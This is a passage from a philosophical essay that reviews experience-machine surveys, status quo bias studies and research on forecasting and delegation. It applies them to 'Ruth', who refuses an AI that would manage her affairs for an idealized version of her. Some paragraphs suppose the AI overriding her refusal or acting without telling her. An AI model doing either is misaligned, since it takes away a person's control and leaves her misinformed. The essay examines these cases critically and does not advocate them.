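| Cleaned-up story | You | about 34% | 0.008 |
| Stranger | Boris, who lives in reality | about 52% | 0.015 |
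| Stranger without a status quo | Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine | 55% | 0.457 |

The p-value is the probability of a rise at least that large if the change of story made no difference to people's answers. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

In Weijers's own versions, you have already tried a machine. You felt that you were making decisions and facing tough situations, although you weren't really doing so, and the experience was vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. These improvements to the story doubled the share of people who would plug in. Asking about a stranger called Boris raised the share again by about as much.

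Weijers designed the last version to remove status quo bias. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Cosker-Rowland 2017) prints it in full. Boris has just learned that somebody has been switching him between reality and a machine all his life, half the time in each, without his noticing. He must now choose one for good. Neither is more familiar to him, so people can't favour one for being the status quo. Of 77 students, 42 thought he should choose the machine.

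This was a rise of about three points, and a rise that large would occur by chance nearly half the time if the change made no difference. So the step that isolates status quo bias most directly showed no reliable effect. But with groups of about 80, the true effect could easily be zero or more than ten points.

The story of Boris's double life changes more than the status quo, because nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. A reader could choose the machine for him because his real life has gone badly. If the share of readers choosing the machine had risen a lot, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

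An earlier run, which is easy to confuse with the 2012 one, gave a different result. In 2011 Weijers tried similar stories on first-year philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. About 48% (45 of 93) would connect the ordinary stranger, and about 60% (75 of 124) would connect the stranger with no status quo. A one-sided test for a rise gave a p-value of 0.051, so the evidence was borderline. The 2011 story said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while the 2012 story said they only felt that they did. On the slides for Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers gives a 12-point gap for this step, which matches the 2011 run and not the published 2012 one.

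Buscicchi treats the whole rise from 16% to 55% as support for the status quo explanation, but nearly all of it happened before the step that removed Boris's status quo. The cleaned-up story still asks you to leave your own life, so status quo bias should affect it about as much as it affects Nozick's. The switch from yourself to Boris is harder to interpret. People may be more attached to their own lives than they would advise a stranger to be, which would be a sort of status quo bias. They may also be less afraid for Boris than for themselves, or overlook the people he would leave behind.

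Weijers calls the last story "relatively bias-free" and concludes that the answers to it don't provide strong evidence for or against hedonism. Of the participants, 45% chose reality for the man in that story, even though he would enjoy himself much more in the machine.

### Answers that ignored the rules

The students also had to explain their choices, and many of their explanations departed from the story. Some said that the machine might fail, though the story rules that out, or that they had responsibilities to others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's test rejected part of the story in this way. Another 10% added to it, for example by calling the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects to counting that group as mistaken, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for staying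 out.

If we exclude the 44% of refusals that seem to rest on misunderstanding the story (about 29 of 66), roughly 37 students still refuse and 13 accept, so about 74% choose reality. Misunderstanding can't explain most of the refusals, unless people's stated reasons are poor guides to their real ones. Weijers thinks they may well be, since people often make up explanations for their gut feelings afterwards.

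In 2018, Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience-machine thought experiment to philosophers and laypeople. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave explanations that ignored or embellished the story, such as one philosopher's "Gf would be sad".

Some philosophers question whether you would survive plugging in. Ben Bramble worries that the machine would kill you by wiping your memory and so replacing you with somebody else. Christopher Belshaw doubts you would survive because the machine would have to change so much of your mind to make you believe you were suddenly rivalling Proust. Buscicchi replies that the story implies you do survive, so these worries are beside the point. That is a fair reply in the debate about hedonism, but it is less satisfactory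 as an explanation of why people refuse, because a sentence in a questionnaire may not convince them that they would survive.

Another explanation is hedonist. Matthew Silverstein argued that people turn down the machine because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant, so pleasure still guides the refusal. Similarly, people avoid the dentist even when going would spare them pain later. Buscicchi finds it plausible that this has some effect but thinks nobody has shown that the effect is large.

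### Losing people and places

The most serious rival explanation to status quo bias is that people don't want to lose particular things. Basil Smith's *Can we test the experience machine?* (2011) criticized De Brigard for using small groups, for saying little about his procedure, and for a comparison in which leaving the machine means losing every relationship you have ever had. Smith thinks it is rational to hold on to valuable things such as people and a familiar place, so choosing to stay need not be the result of bias.

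Smith ran his own versions on people in two countries, not all of them students. In one version, leaving the machine meant making new relationships and getting used to a new place, and 71% stayed. In another, reality contained copies of everyone and everything, so life would go on exactly as before. Weijers accepts that Smith's experiments show De Brigard's design may have made status quo bias look considerably stronger than it is, but he thinks some of the effect would remain after correcting for this.

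Smith also doubted that any questionnaire could work, because someone ticking a box isn't in the state of mind of a person who really faces the choice. Buscicchi answers that this may be an advantage, since people may reason better when they are calm. A calm answer may be a better guide to what is valuable, but Smith has a point if the question is what people would actually do.

Weijers looked at relationships in the 2018 study. He recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and checked that they were paying attention. The first group, of 140 people, read a story set in 2062 in which they were offered a permanent place in a machine of their own. They would meet no real people there, but they would have interesting conversations with enhanced versions of their favourite ones. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said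 they should accept. This is much higher than in 2012, even compared with the cleaned-up story used then. But the 2018 participants were older and more varied, and they read a different text, which also promised freedom from illness and disability.

A second group of 101 read the same story, with the added detail that all your family and friends have already accepted places in machines of their own and you will have no more contact with them wherever you live. In this group, 68% said they should accept. If the addition made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

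So 26 percentage points of the refusals seem to depend on having friends and family around. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. That may be an overstatement, because a world that your friends have all left is lonelier, and a hedonist would also expect more people to leave it. Participants may also have treated the acceptance of the offer by everyone they trust as a recommendation.

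The added sentence also removes most of the status quo, because you can't keep your old life by staying once everyone has gone. A person who simply dislikes change and a person who loves her family would both have less reason to refuse, so you can't tell the two motives apart from the rise alone.

Weijers also looked at which people were more likely to plug in. In the first group, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept. In the second, so were people with supportive relationships, perhaps because people with good friends would miss them most. He admitted that he was "fishing", since he had tested many variables without correcting for their number, so these patterns may not hold up.

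In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) tries to separate attachment to people from attachment to places. Suppose you must enter a machine that can copy either all the people you like or all the places you like. He expects you to choose the people. He also expects that if every other human had vanished, you would prefer simulated friends to the real but empty town. He collected no answers to these questions, so they show only what he finds obvious, but they raise a useful doubt about what people are attached to. Refusing a perfect simulation of one's family looks more like an error if an experience of them would do just as well. Someone who wants her actual sister, however, isn't making a mistake when she turns down a copy.

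### When both lives are equally pleasant

Cosker-Rowland argued that the machine in Weijers's last story is so much more enjoyable than reality that a person could value reality and still choose the machine for Boris, because the pleasure outweighs it. Choosing the machine would then give little evidence about whether reality matters. De Brigard's results suggest the same, since many more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

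Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy. Boris has had half his best experiences in the real world and half in the machine. He must choose a new life in one or the other, and he will be just as happy either way. Of 81 people on Mechanical Turk, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

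The form had no box for "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist ought to say. Buscicchi thinks this mistake severely undermines the study. Cosker-Rowland replies that participants had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that either life would do. People who didn't care should also have split about evenly between the boxes. This reply seems to show that most of them favoured reality at least slightly.

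Choosing a real life over an equally pleasant simulated one doesn't show how much someone values reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the freebie problem. Choosing the real life means giving up no pleasure, so it makes sense to choose it even if you think there is only a small chance that reality matters. The same problem affects Smith's version, in which reality is an exact copy of the life you know. To measure how much people value reality, an experiment has to make them give up something for it, as Nozick's original story did.

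Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have another objection to equal-pleasure comparisons. People may choose the real life because it can help others and is therefore morally better than a life in a tank, although the question is which life is better for the person living it. The form told readers to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, but people given such instructions on other forms still mentioned their families.

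Even so, this result is worth comparing with De Brigard's undescribed version, where the real life also offered no obvious gain or loss in pleasure. Only 54% chose the real life there, compared with 90% for Boris. De Brigard's students would have had to give up the only life they knew, while Boris has no such life to give up. The samples and wording differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a gap this wide is hard to explain unless something about one's existing life holds people back.

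### A pill, and pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested whether the machinery puts people off. They replaced the tank with a pill that gives pleasurable experiences, and also tried a pill that improves overall functioning. In their short version of Nozick's story, 29% of participants said they would use the machine, and 53% said they would take the experience pill.

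This might mean that people object to tanks and electrodes more than to unreal pleasure. Buscicchi disagrees, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. They still see their real friends and go to their real jobs, but feel happier than the facts warrant. On his reading, the pill is a different thought experiment, and more people should be expected to accept it if they care about contact with reality. A status quo explanation also fits, since taking a pill disrupts a person's life much less than moving into a tank. The result is interesting mainly because 47% still refused the pill.

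In a 2021 study from a Chinese university, K. Inglis described a machine that gives constant pleasure like that of heroin, with no simulated world, and asked whether a future in which every sentient being was plugged into one would be good. Only 5.3% of participants said yes. Inglis takes this as evidence against hedonism, but people may have imagined such a life as boring or disgusting, and a question about every sentient being invites moral judgements as well as judgements about what is good for a person. The study provides little evidence about how the status quo affects people's answers.

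### How much status quo bias explains

Weijers's sequence allows a rough estimate of how much of the refusal is bias. In 2012, 84% of students refused Nozick's machine. If only the last step measures status quo bias, the bias accounts for about three of the 84 points, or about 12 if one uses the earlier run. Counting the whole shift from choosing for oneself to choosing for Boris, on the grounds that people cling irrationally to their own lives, adds 18 points, for a total of 21 in 2012, or a quarter of the refusals. Weijers wrote "25%" on a slide in 2018, with question marks on both sides, and then wondered whether most or all of it was about keeping relationships.

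The upper figure is generous, for the reasons already given about Boris. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) now names risk aversion, alongside status quo bias, as a possible influence on the choice. Risk aversion would also weaken when the risk falls on a stranger, and it need not be an error. Nozick's story rules out the risks, but someone who has never trusted a machine that far may not be able to feel safe.

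De Brigard also points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. The parallel is real, but those users can log off and generally know the world is virtual. His title overstates what his experiments can support. Three of his 24 students would have left a pleasant simulation for a maximum security prison, so reality seems to matter a great deal, at least to them.

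The reversed cases appear to show a stronger pull toward the status quo than the Boris case does, since half of De Brigard's students turned down Monaco. One explanation is that people are attached less to the status quo itself than to what is in it. The person whose doorbell Mr. Smith rings has a home and friends to lose, but the story gives Boris no particular home or companions, so removing his status quo takes away little that anyone would miss. This also fits Weijers's result about friends and family. Whether the preference is a bias then depends on whether such attachment is a mistake, and under Cohen's principle about preserving valuable things, it isn't.

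Valuing reality probably explains more of the refusals than status quo bias does. In the 2012 survey, 45% chose reality for Boris even though neither life was more familiar to him and the machine was much more fun. Some of them may have disliked machines or had a moral scruple they were told to ignore, so 45% is more likely to overestimate than underestimate how many valued reality. But nearly everyone chose reality for him when he would lose nothing by it.

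On this evidence, status quo bias in the strict sense explains between almost none and about a quarter of the refusals of Nozick's machine. The figure would be much higher only if people's love of their own families counted as part of the bias.

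## What other refused changes show about fear, ignorance and later approval

People often turn down changes in everyday life, as when they renew the same insurance, stay in jobs they complain about or put off having children. The critic thinks status quo bias, fear or ignorance explains Ruth's refusal, and researchers have looked for all three in choices like these. Some of the choices were hypothetical, but others affected people's money, work and relationships.

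### Keeping what one already has

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, students chose whether to invest a large inheritance from a great-uncle in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some read that they had inherited money. Others read that the great-uncle had already invested much of it in one of the four, and that the taxes and fees for switching were insignificant.

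Of the students who started with money, 32% chose the municipal bonds. The figure was 47% when the great-uncle already held them and 21% when he held something else. The other investments moved less, and the 47% stands for 9 students out of 19, so this question proves little by itself. But most of the options in the questionnaire behaved the same way. From all the answers together, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if a share N of people would choose an option when nothing is the status quo, then

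share who choose it as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share who choose it as a departure from the status quo = 0.83N.

On these figures, about a sixth of the people who would otherwise accept a change refuse it because of the status quo, however popular the change is. We can use that fraction to calculate how many refusals are due to the status quo.

| Would choose the change on neutral terms | Accept it as a departure from the status quo | Refuse it | Share of refusals due to the status quo |
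|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 41% | 59% | 15% |
| 30% | 25% | 75% | 7% |

So a critic who blames *most* refusals of idealization on a bias of this size must assume that nearly everyone would accept idealization on neutral terms, which nobody has shown. But the formula comes from hypothetical decisions, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected status quo bias to be stronger in real life, where people have habits and commitments.

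Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but only about 3% did. To check whether employees simply liked their plans, they compared new enrollees with people of the same age who had enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, half of the long-standing members were in the old Blue Cross plan, compared with a quarter of the new enrollees. Among those aged 21 to 31, the figures were 27% and 6%.

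Not all of this was inertia. The Blue Cross plan let people choose their own doctor, which helped them keep the same one for years. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan with the same freedom, 466 members moved to it within a year, while no other plan gained or lost more than 60 people in any year. People seem to have been more attached to their doctors, or at least to a familiar kind of plan, than to the plan they already had. People in the experience-machine surveys seemed to be attached to friends and family in a similar way.

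The results of a Californian survey by Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, are harder to explain by attachment. They asked households, some of which had much more reliable electricity than others, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2% of the households with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the households with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable kind. People are rarely attached to power cuts, but a household that has lived with them for years may have bought a generator and no longer own a freezer, so the two groups may still have had somewhat different needs.

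The effect also appears with car insurance. In Pennsylvania, drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave up part of it for a lower premium, and 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra to get the full right, and 20% did.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, published their plans and then repeated four of the 1988 questions with two groups of Americans, 311 and 316 people. They judged that the original groups were too small to give precise estimates. The bias appeared again when people divided a road-safety budget, chose between jobs at different colleges and invested the great-uncle's money. It was strongest for the budget and weakest for the investment, where two of the four options showed no statistically reliable effect.

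The status quo effect largely disappeared in a question about the colour of a new car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colours they like, and that swapping one for another involves no cost or uncertainty. In the question about jobs, participants may have thought about moving house and making new friends, though the question mentioned neither. If so, some of the "bias" was ordinary prudence. Xiao and colleagues also point out that they tested only the effect of describing an option as the status quo, not attachment to a choice people had really made. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had tried to test such attachment by having students choose aircraft leases for two consecutive years at an imaginary airline, and got a reliable effect in only two of four versions.

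Ruth knows the village well and has a settled view of it, so status quo bias probably has little to do with her wish to stay there. She has no settled view about an AI running her affairs, so the bias could easily sway her on that question. She might sincerely deny that it did, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students also doubted that they had the bias, even though they accepted that people in general did.

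### How a change will feel

Fear of a change is partly a prediction about how it will feel, and people make such predictions badly. In a 1998 study, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson and their colleagues asked assistant professors how getting or being denied tenure would affect their happiness. The professors expected the effect to last about five years. But among people who had already been through the decision, those denied tenure weren't reliably less happy than those who got it. Gilbert and Wilson argue that people underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment and how much else will be going on in their lives.

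If Ruth refuses because she expects to grieve for years over a house the AI would have her sell, she is probably overestimating how long the grief would last. But people also overestimate how long good feelings last, so she would probably get less lasting pleasure from well-managed savings than either she or the critic imagines.

This matters when she can't check the AI's work, because how often the AI must be right then depends on how the loss from a mistake compares with the gain from a success. If she exaggerates both by the same factor, the required accuracy doesn't change. So the critic needs evidence that people exaggerate the losses more than the gains.

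In an experiment reported in *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds could let a simulated coin decide. Over a year it produced 22,511 usable tosses. People asked whether to quit a job, end a relationship, go back to school, go on a diet or grow a beard, or wrote a question of their own. Levitt surveyed them after two months and again after six.

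Many people followed the coin. Those who got heads, which meant making a change, were about 25 percentage points more likely to report having made one, though the effect was much smaller for important decisions. People who made changes were happier than people who didn't, but that could be because different kinds of people make changes. The coin toss avoids this problem because chance alone determined who got heads. The two groups were therefore alike beforehand, and any later difference in happiness must come from the toss. On important decisions, people who got heads were happier six months later than people who got tails. Levitt estimated that making the change raised the happiness of those who followed the coin by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. Less important decisions made no measurable difference to happiness.

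If people weigh important decisions correctly, those who can't decide should do about equally well whichever option they choose. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about big changes. But the benefit of making a change wasn't detectable after two months, and only 8,159 completed surveys came back after six months. His participants were mostly young, educated fans of his work who were willing to toss a coin over their jobs and relationships.

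Even if the result holds generally, it applies only to people who are undecided. Levitt remarks that divorce might devastate a typical married person and still be right for someone on the verge of it. Ruth isn't on the verge of accepting. If she were torn, the result would suggest that she shouldn't treat "I can't decide" as a reason for leaving things as they are.

The experiment also left the decision to the participants, who could ignore the coin, as many did. Ruth could get much of the benefit in the same way, from an AI that gives her a push when she hesitates but leaves the decision to her.

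### Not foreseeing one's own changes

Ruth may also be ignorant about herself. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people of every age believe they have changed a lot but will change little in the future. They recruited most of their about 19,000 participants through the website of a popular television show. In the first study, 7,519 adults took a short personality test. Some then answered it again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

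For instance, 30-year-olds predicted less change over the next decade than 40-year-olds remembered over the past one. A similar gap appeared when other participants rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security, and when others said whether their best friend, favourite food and favourite hobby had changed or would change. The gap in values and preferences shrank with age but remained among people over fifty.

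In a smaller study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for the chance to indulge their present tastes later.

The obvious weakness is that the older participants may have misremembered how much they had changed. Christian Jarrett made this criticism in the British Psychological Society's magazine within days (Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*), and said that data on actual change would make the illusion easier to believe in. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by comparing their results with a separate survey of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means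 no change and lower numbers mean more change, the real change was 0.52, the remembered change 0.51 and the predicted change 0.65. So people seemed to remember past change fairly accurately but underestimate future change. However, the comparison involves different people and different tests. People also answer a little carelessly each time they take a test, which makes the real change look bigger than it was.

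Harris and Busseri (2019) raised another challenge, using a survey that had followed Americans for decades and asked them to predict their future satisfaction with life. They reported that most people were either accurate or expected too *much* change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that Harris and Busseri had looked at averages, which barely moved even though individuals' satisfaction rose and fell a good deal. In their own analysis of 3,909 people, participants underestimated how much their satisfaction would change, though those over 75 seemed to overestimate it.

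This reply has its own problem, because people can predict no change without being under an illusion. If a woman thinks her satisfaction is as likely to rise as to fall, her best single guess is today's level, even if she is sure it will change. Similarly, if she thinks there is a 40% chance that she will have a different best friend in ten years, she should predict that she will have the same one. A hundred people like her would all predict no change, and ten years later about forty would report one.

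This objection applies less to one of the 2013 follow-ups, because it simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. The gap appeared there too, though that study also relied on memory. No single objection covers all the studies, so it still seems likely that people underestimate their future changes, but the size of the error is uncertain.

People may make the same mistake about others. According to the news site *Silicon Canals*, the 2026 paper *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compared 887 American adults' estimates of how much various traits change between the ages of 15 and 90 with records of 166,971 people in four countries. In a typical version of the analysis, the site reports, participants underestimated the net change in personality about 90% of the time.

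If Ruth refuses because she doesn't want to become someone else, these results should make her less confident that refusing will prevent it. She may change more between sixty and seventy than she expects, with or without an AI. She may also be giving up too much to protect tastes she is going to lose, as people did with the concert tickets.

But the same ignorance is a reason not to accept a plan fixed in advance. If the AI worked out once what a better-informed Ruth would want and then arranged the next twenty years to match, it would be making the mistake that Quoidbach and colleagues describe. Someone who is likely to change more than she thinks has reason to keep her arrangements easy to revise, which doesn't support handing them over permanently.

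### Traits people won't give up

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as how comfortable they feel with other people, than less fundamental ones such as memory. Their moral views predicted whether they wanted the drugs to be legal, but not whether they would take them. So their reluctance apparently came from concern about who they are rather than from moral objections.

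When the advertising slogan described the drug as *enabling* people to be who they are instead of *enhancing* them, interest in improving a fundamental trait rose, and the preference for improving less fundamental traits disappeared.

The critic seems too quick to conclude that a reluctance can't have been worth much if a slogan can remove it. One slogan says that the drug will make you better than you are, and the other says that it will remove something that stops you from being yourself. A person who cares about staying herself has good reason to prefer the second, if she believes it. Advertisers also write slogans to be believed, so the change in answers may show how easily people accept a promise rather than how little they care about its content. A better test would tell both groups exactly what the drug does to people after a year and then see whether the slogan still made a difference.

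Idealization can be described in the same two ways. An AI could tell Ruth that it will act for an improved version of her, or that it will help her get what she really wants. Berlin worried about the second description, and these results suggest that it would persuade her.

### Letting someone else choose

The evidence so far concerns changes to people's lives and characters. Ruth also objects to handing over decisions, which experiments suggest people are quite willing to do in some circumstances.

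In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025), 674 people faced sixteen small investment problems. In each one, a participant could pay 25 cents to have their own choice count or let a stranger called Pat choose for free. Participants knew only that Pat was another participant, who had usually made the most common choice.

Some participants had already worked through the problems, and their earlier choices would stand if they kept control. They let Pat decide 31% of the time. Participants who were seeing the problems for the first time, and had to pick an option if they kept control, let Pat decide 55% of the time. Another group had seen the problems before but had to choose again, and they let Pat decide 46% of the time. Pat was the same for every group, so having to think about the choice was apparently enough to make many people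 give it up.

People were selective about handing over control. In another experiment, those who learned that Pat made unusual choices were 17 percentage points less likely to do so. When the alternative was a random pick, 21% handed over control if their earlier choice would otherwise stand, and 36% if they would otherwise have to choose afresh. People gave up control more often when they could see what Pat had chosen, 60% of the time with an earlier choice in place and 68% without one. This was partly because Pat had picked the same option as they had about half the time, so they could get it without paying the fee.

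The stakes were a few dollars, and Pat is an ordinary person, not an AI with an estimate of what a better-informed participant would want. Still, two things follow for Ruth. First, if people hand over decisions partly to save themselves the trouble, someone who accepts idealization may only want to avoid the effort of deciding. Her acceptance is then weak evidence that she trusts the result. Idealization might even reverse that acceptance. A self that "thought faster" would find thinking easier, and the people for whom keeping control took the least thought kept it most often. An idealized self might therefore want to make more of its own decisions than the actual person does, at least where it has no reason to think that someone else would choose better.

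The other concerns what Ruth could reasonably ask for. People were more willing to hand over a decision when they could see the choice first, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that chatbot users prefer systems that ask what they want over systems that infer it. Neither result implies that Ruth would accept if the AI showed her its plan, but both give the AI a good reason to show her before it concludes that she doesn't want help.

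No one should guess her attitude from the sort of person she is, either. Dykstra and colleagues asked people to predict who would give up control. They expected women to do so 11 or 12 points more often than men, and people without a degree 7 to 9 points more often than graduates. Neither difference was robust. The only difference that was both robust and correctly predicted was that younger participants gave up control more often.

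### When people approve afterwards

Suppose the AI overrides Ruth's refusal, and five years later she is glad. If the change itself made her approve, her approval has the same weakness as Willing Ruth's consent, even though the critic could call it an admission that she was wrong to refuse.

In "Big Decisions" (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child and did become boring, but he was happy.

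His fear was entirely accurate, so it is odd to call it a bias. He just didn't foresee that he wouldn't mind. The father is glad of this, but his earlier self might have thought it the worst part, because he would lose the wish for lively conversation as well as the conversation itself. Ullmann-Margalit argues that a decision this big changes a person's beliefs and desires, so the person may judge it by different standards before and after. Neither set of standards is automatically the right one.

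L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) sharpens the problem with the example of a single chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful, that they would never go back, and that a mere human can't understand what it is like. Paul argues that you can't make this choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how much you would value it, because you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one.

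Your friends' testimony is good evidence that you would be happy as a vampire, even if you can't imagine being one. But if becoming a vampire includes coming to love being one, they would all say the same thing whether or not there was anything wonderful to discover. Their testimony is therefore very good evidence of what your later attitude would be, but much weaker evidence about whether to want that attitude now.

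Rosemary Carter argued in "Justifying Paternalism" (1977) that interfering with people for their own good can be justified if they consent, even afterwards. She excluded consent that the interference itself produces in the wrong way, as brainwashing does. Otherwise, anyone could justify any interference by making it thorough enough to produce consent.

The exception is easy to apply at the extremes. If you give Fred box B against his instructions and he finds the diamond, he approves because he has learned a fact that was true whatever he felt about it. You could have changed his mind beforehand by opening the lid. If captors keep a man awake for weeks until he loves them, his approval rests on nothing he could have learned beforehand. Ruth's approval would probably come partly from what she had learned and partly from how she had changed. She might have learned that the AI was honest and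 good with money. She might also have made friends in the city, lost the habit of running her own affairs, and stopped caring whether she ran them.

Evidence could help to separate these sources. The simplest step is to tell some people who have refused a change everything that those who went ahead found out, including the drawbacks. If they then accept about as often as those who went ahead come to approve, the approval probably comes from learning. If only those who went through the change approve, they either learned something that words can't convey or came to care about different things.

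Trying the change temporarily can help distinguish those two possibilities. Suppose the AI runs Ruth's affairs for three months and then hands them back. Once she is used to deciding for herself again, she can say whether she wants the arrangement back. If she does, that is much better evidence than praise from someone still living under it, because an attitude that depends on the arrangement has had time to fade. The method works for hiring a financial manager or taking a pill that wears off, but not for having children or becoming a vampire. It also works less well the longer the trial lasts, since some changes in what people care about are permanent.

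It also helps to know whether people would have approved of the opposite outcome. If parents are glad they had children and childless people are glad they didn't, nobody can use that gladness to decide whether to have children. Levitt's coin toss allows a check of this kind because it assigned the advice by chance. In the published version of the study, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2021), people facing important decisions were more satisfied with what they had decided if the coin came up for change than if it came up for staying put. So people don't simply approve of whatever happens to them. But the result doesn't show why the changers were more satisfied. Someone who leaves a bad job has often learned something about the job, and may also have come to care less about security.

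Ruth could also check the outcome against her earlier standards. Before the AI does anything, she could write down what would count as success and failure. Success might mean, for example, that she still sees her sister every week and isn't poorer. Friends can help to judge the result. Levitt asked participants to name somebody who could confirm what they had done, and about 30% did. Ullmann-Margalit's father would fail his earlier test, because he had dismissed boring people beforehand. That wouldn't prove that he was wrong to have the child, but he couldn't claim that his earlier self had simply misjudged the facts.

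Even if Ruth's approval passes all these checks, it may not cover everything the AI did. She may be delighted with her pension and still resent that the AI ignored her. Silver made a similar point about Samuel's early start at university. Regret needs the same checks. If five years of having everything decided for her have made Ruth anxious, she may regret a decision that went well by every standard she wrote down. Her regret would not prove that her refusal was sound, just as her gladness would not prove that it was a mistake.

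## How a biased refusal could be told from a sound one

The experience machine gives its users pleasure but also false beliefs, whereas the idealized Ruth is the actual Ruth with more true beliefs and fewer mistakes. Someone who refuses the machine because she would rather know the truth has, if anything, a reason to favor idealization. So the finding that 84% of students refused Nozick's machine is not evidence that people would refuse idealization, or that they should.

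The contrast is limited because the new facts go into the AI's model, and the actual Ruth learns nothing unless the AI explains itself. If it acted without telling her, she might wrongly believe for years that she had chosen her own bank, rather like the person in the tank, who is wrong about their own life. The surveys about Boris in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* give only weak evidence of whether people mind. The 2011 stories let people in the machine make real decisions. Removing those decisions from the 2012 stories had no consistent effect on the answers, but the students were different, and readers could easily miss a change of a sentence or two.

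As with the machine, people's answers about idealization may depend on which option they take to be the present state. Bostrom and Ord mention that credit card companies lobbied to have shops call the gap between card and cash prices a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge", because customers mind paying extra more than they mind missing a saving. Similarly, letting an AI start acting on what a better-informed you would want sounds like giving up control, while making it stop sounds like giving up good advice.

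### A reversed question about idealization

Researchers could test whether a refusal is biased by randomly assigning people to three groups. The start group reads that decisions about their money, housing and work follow what they ask for, and says whether the decisions should start following their idealized self. The stop group reads that these decisions have always followed their idealized self, and says whether that should end. The neutral group reads that they are moving to a country that offers both arrangements and must choose one on arrival.

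*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) is a recent model for the three-way design. A chatbot presented people with decisions in status quo, neutral and non-status-quo versions. The share choosing one way of dividing a budget rose from 14% to 51% when the chatbot presented it as the existing arrangement. The share choosing a particular job rose from 53% to 70%, and an investment question showed no reliable effect. Because the effect varies so much between decisions, the idealization experiment should ask about several kinds of decision.

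The figures below are invented. They give the share of each group that wants decisions to follow their own requests.

| If refusals come mostly from | Start group | Neutral group | Stop group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Something else | 80% | 75% | 70% |

In the upper row, 55 of the 80 points of refusal disappear once neither option is the present state, so the status quo accounts for about 69% of the refusals. In the lower row it accounts for about 6%. A critic who blames status quo bias expects something like the upper row, which would be a remarkably large effect. At the rate Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated, if 75% of people would accept an arrangement on neutral terms, about 62% should still accept it as a change, not 20%. The critic could also blame ignorance or fear, but those might produce the lower row, since people who are afraid of the AI would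 want to stop as well as refuse to start. A result like the lower row would therefore rule out only status quo bias.

Those who think refusal can be sound mostly expect the result in the lower row, though two of their arguments predict a gap. If Cohen is right about preserving valuable things, people may reasonably want to keep whichever arrangement they have built their lives around. And people who refuse because they can't check the AI's work have less reason to refuse once the AI has served them for decades. So a gap wouldn't prove bias either.

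The view that idealized selves can't judge the refusal makes no prediction about these percentages, because it concerns authority and not psychology. But if the results matched the lower row, the critic couldn't, on this view, dismiss them by having an AI calculate that idealized participants would all have voted to continue. The view also predicts that such calculations would vary with the traits the designers chose to remove.

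### What the stories must hold equal

People who stop must not lose anything they would keep by continuing. Relationships made a large difference to the answers in Weijers's 2018 study, so both stories should say that participants keep their home, their job and everyone they know, whatever they answer. The stop group needs to be told this explicitly, because the AI may have found them their home and job.

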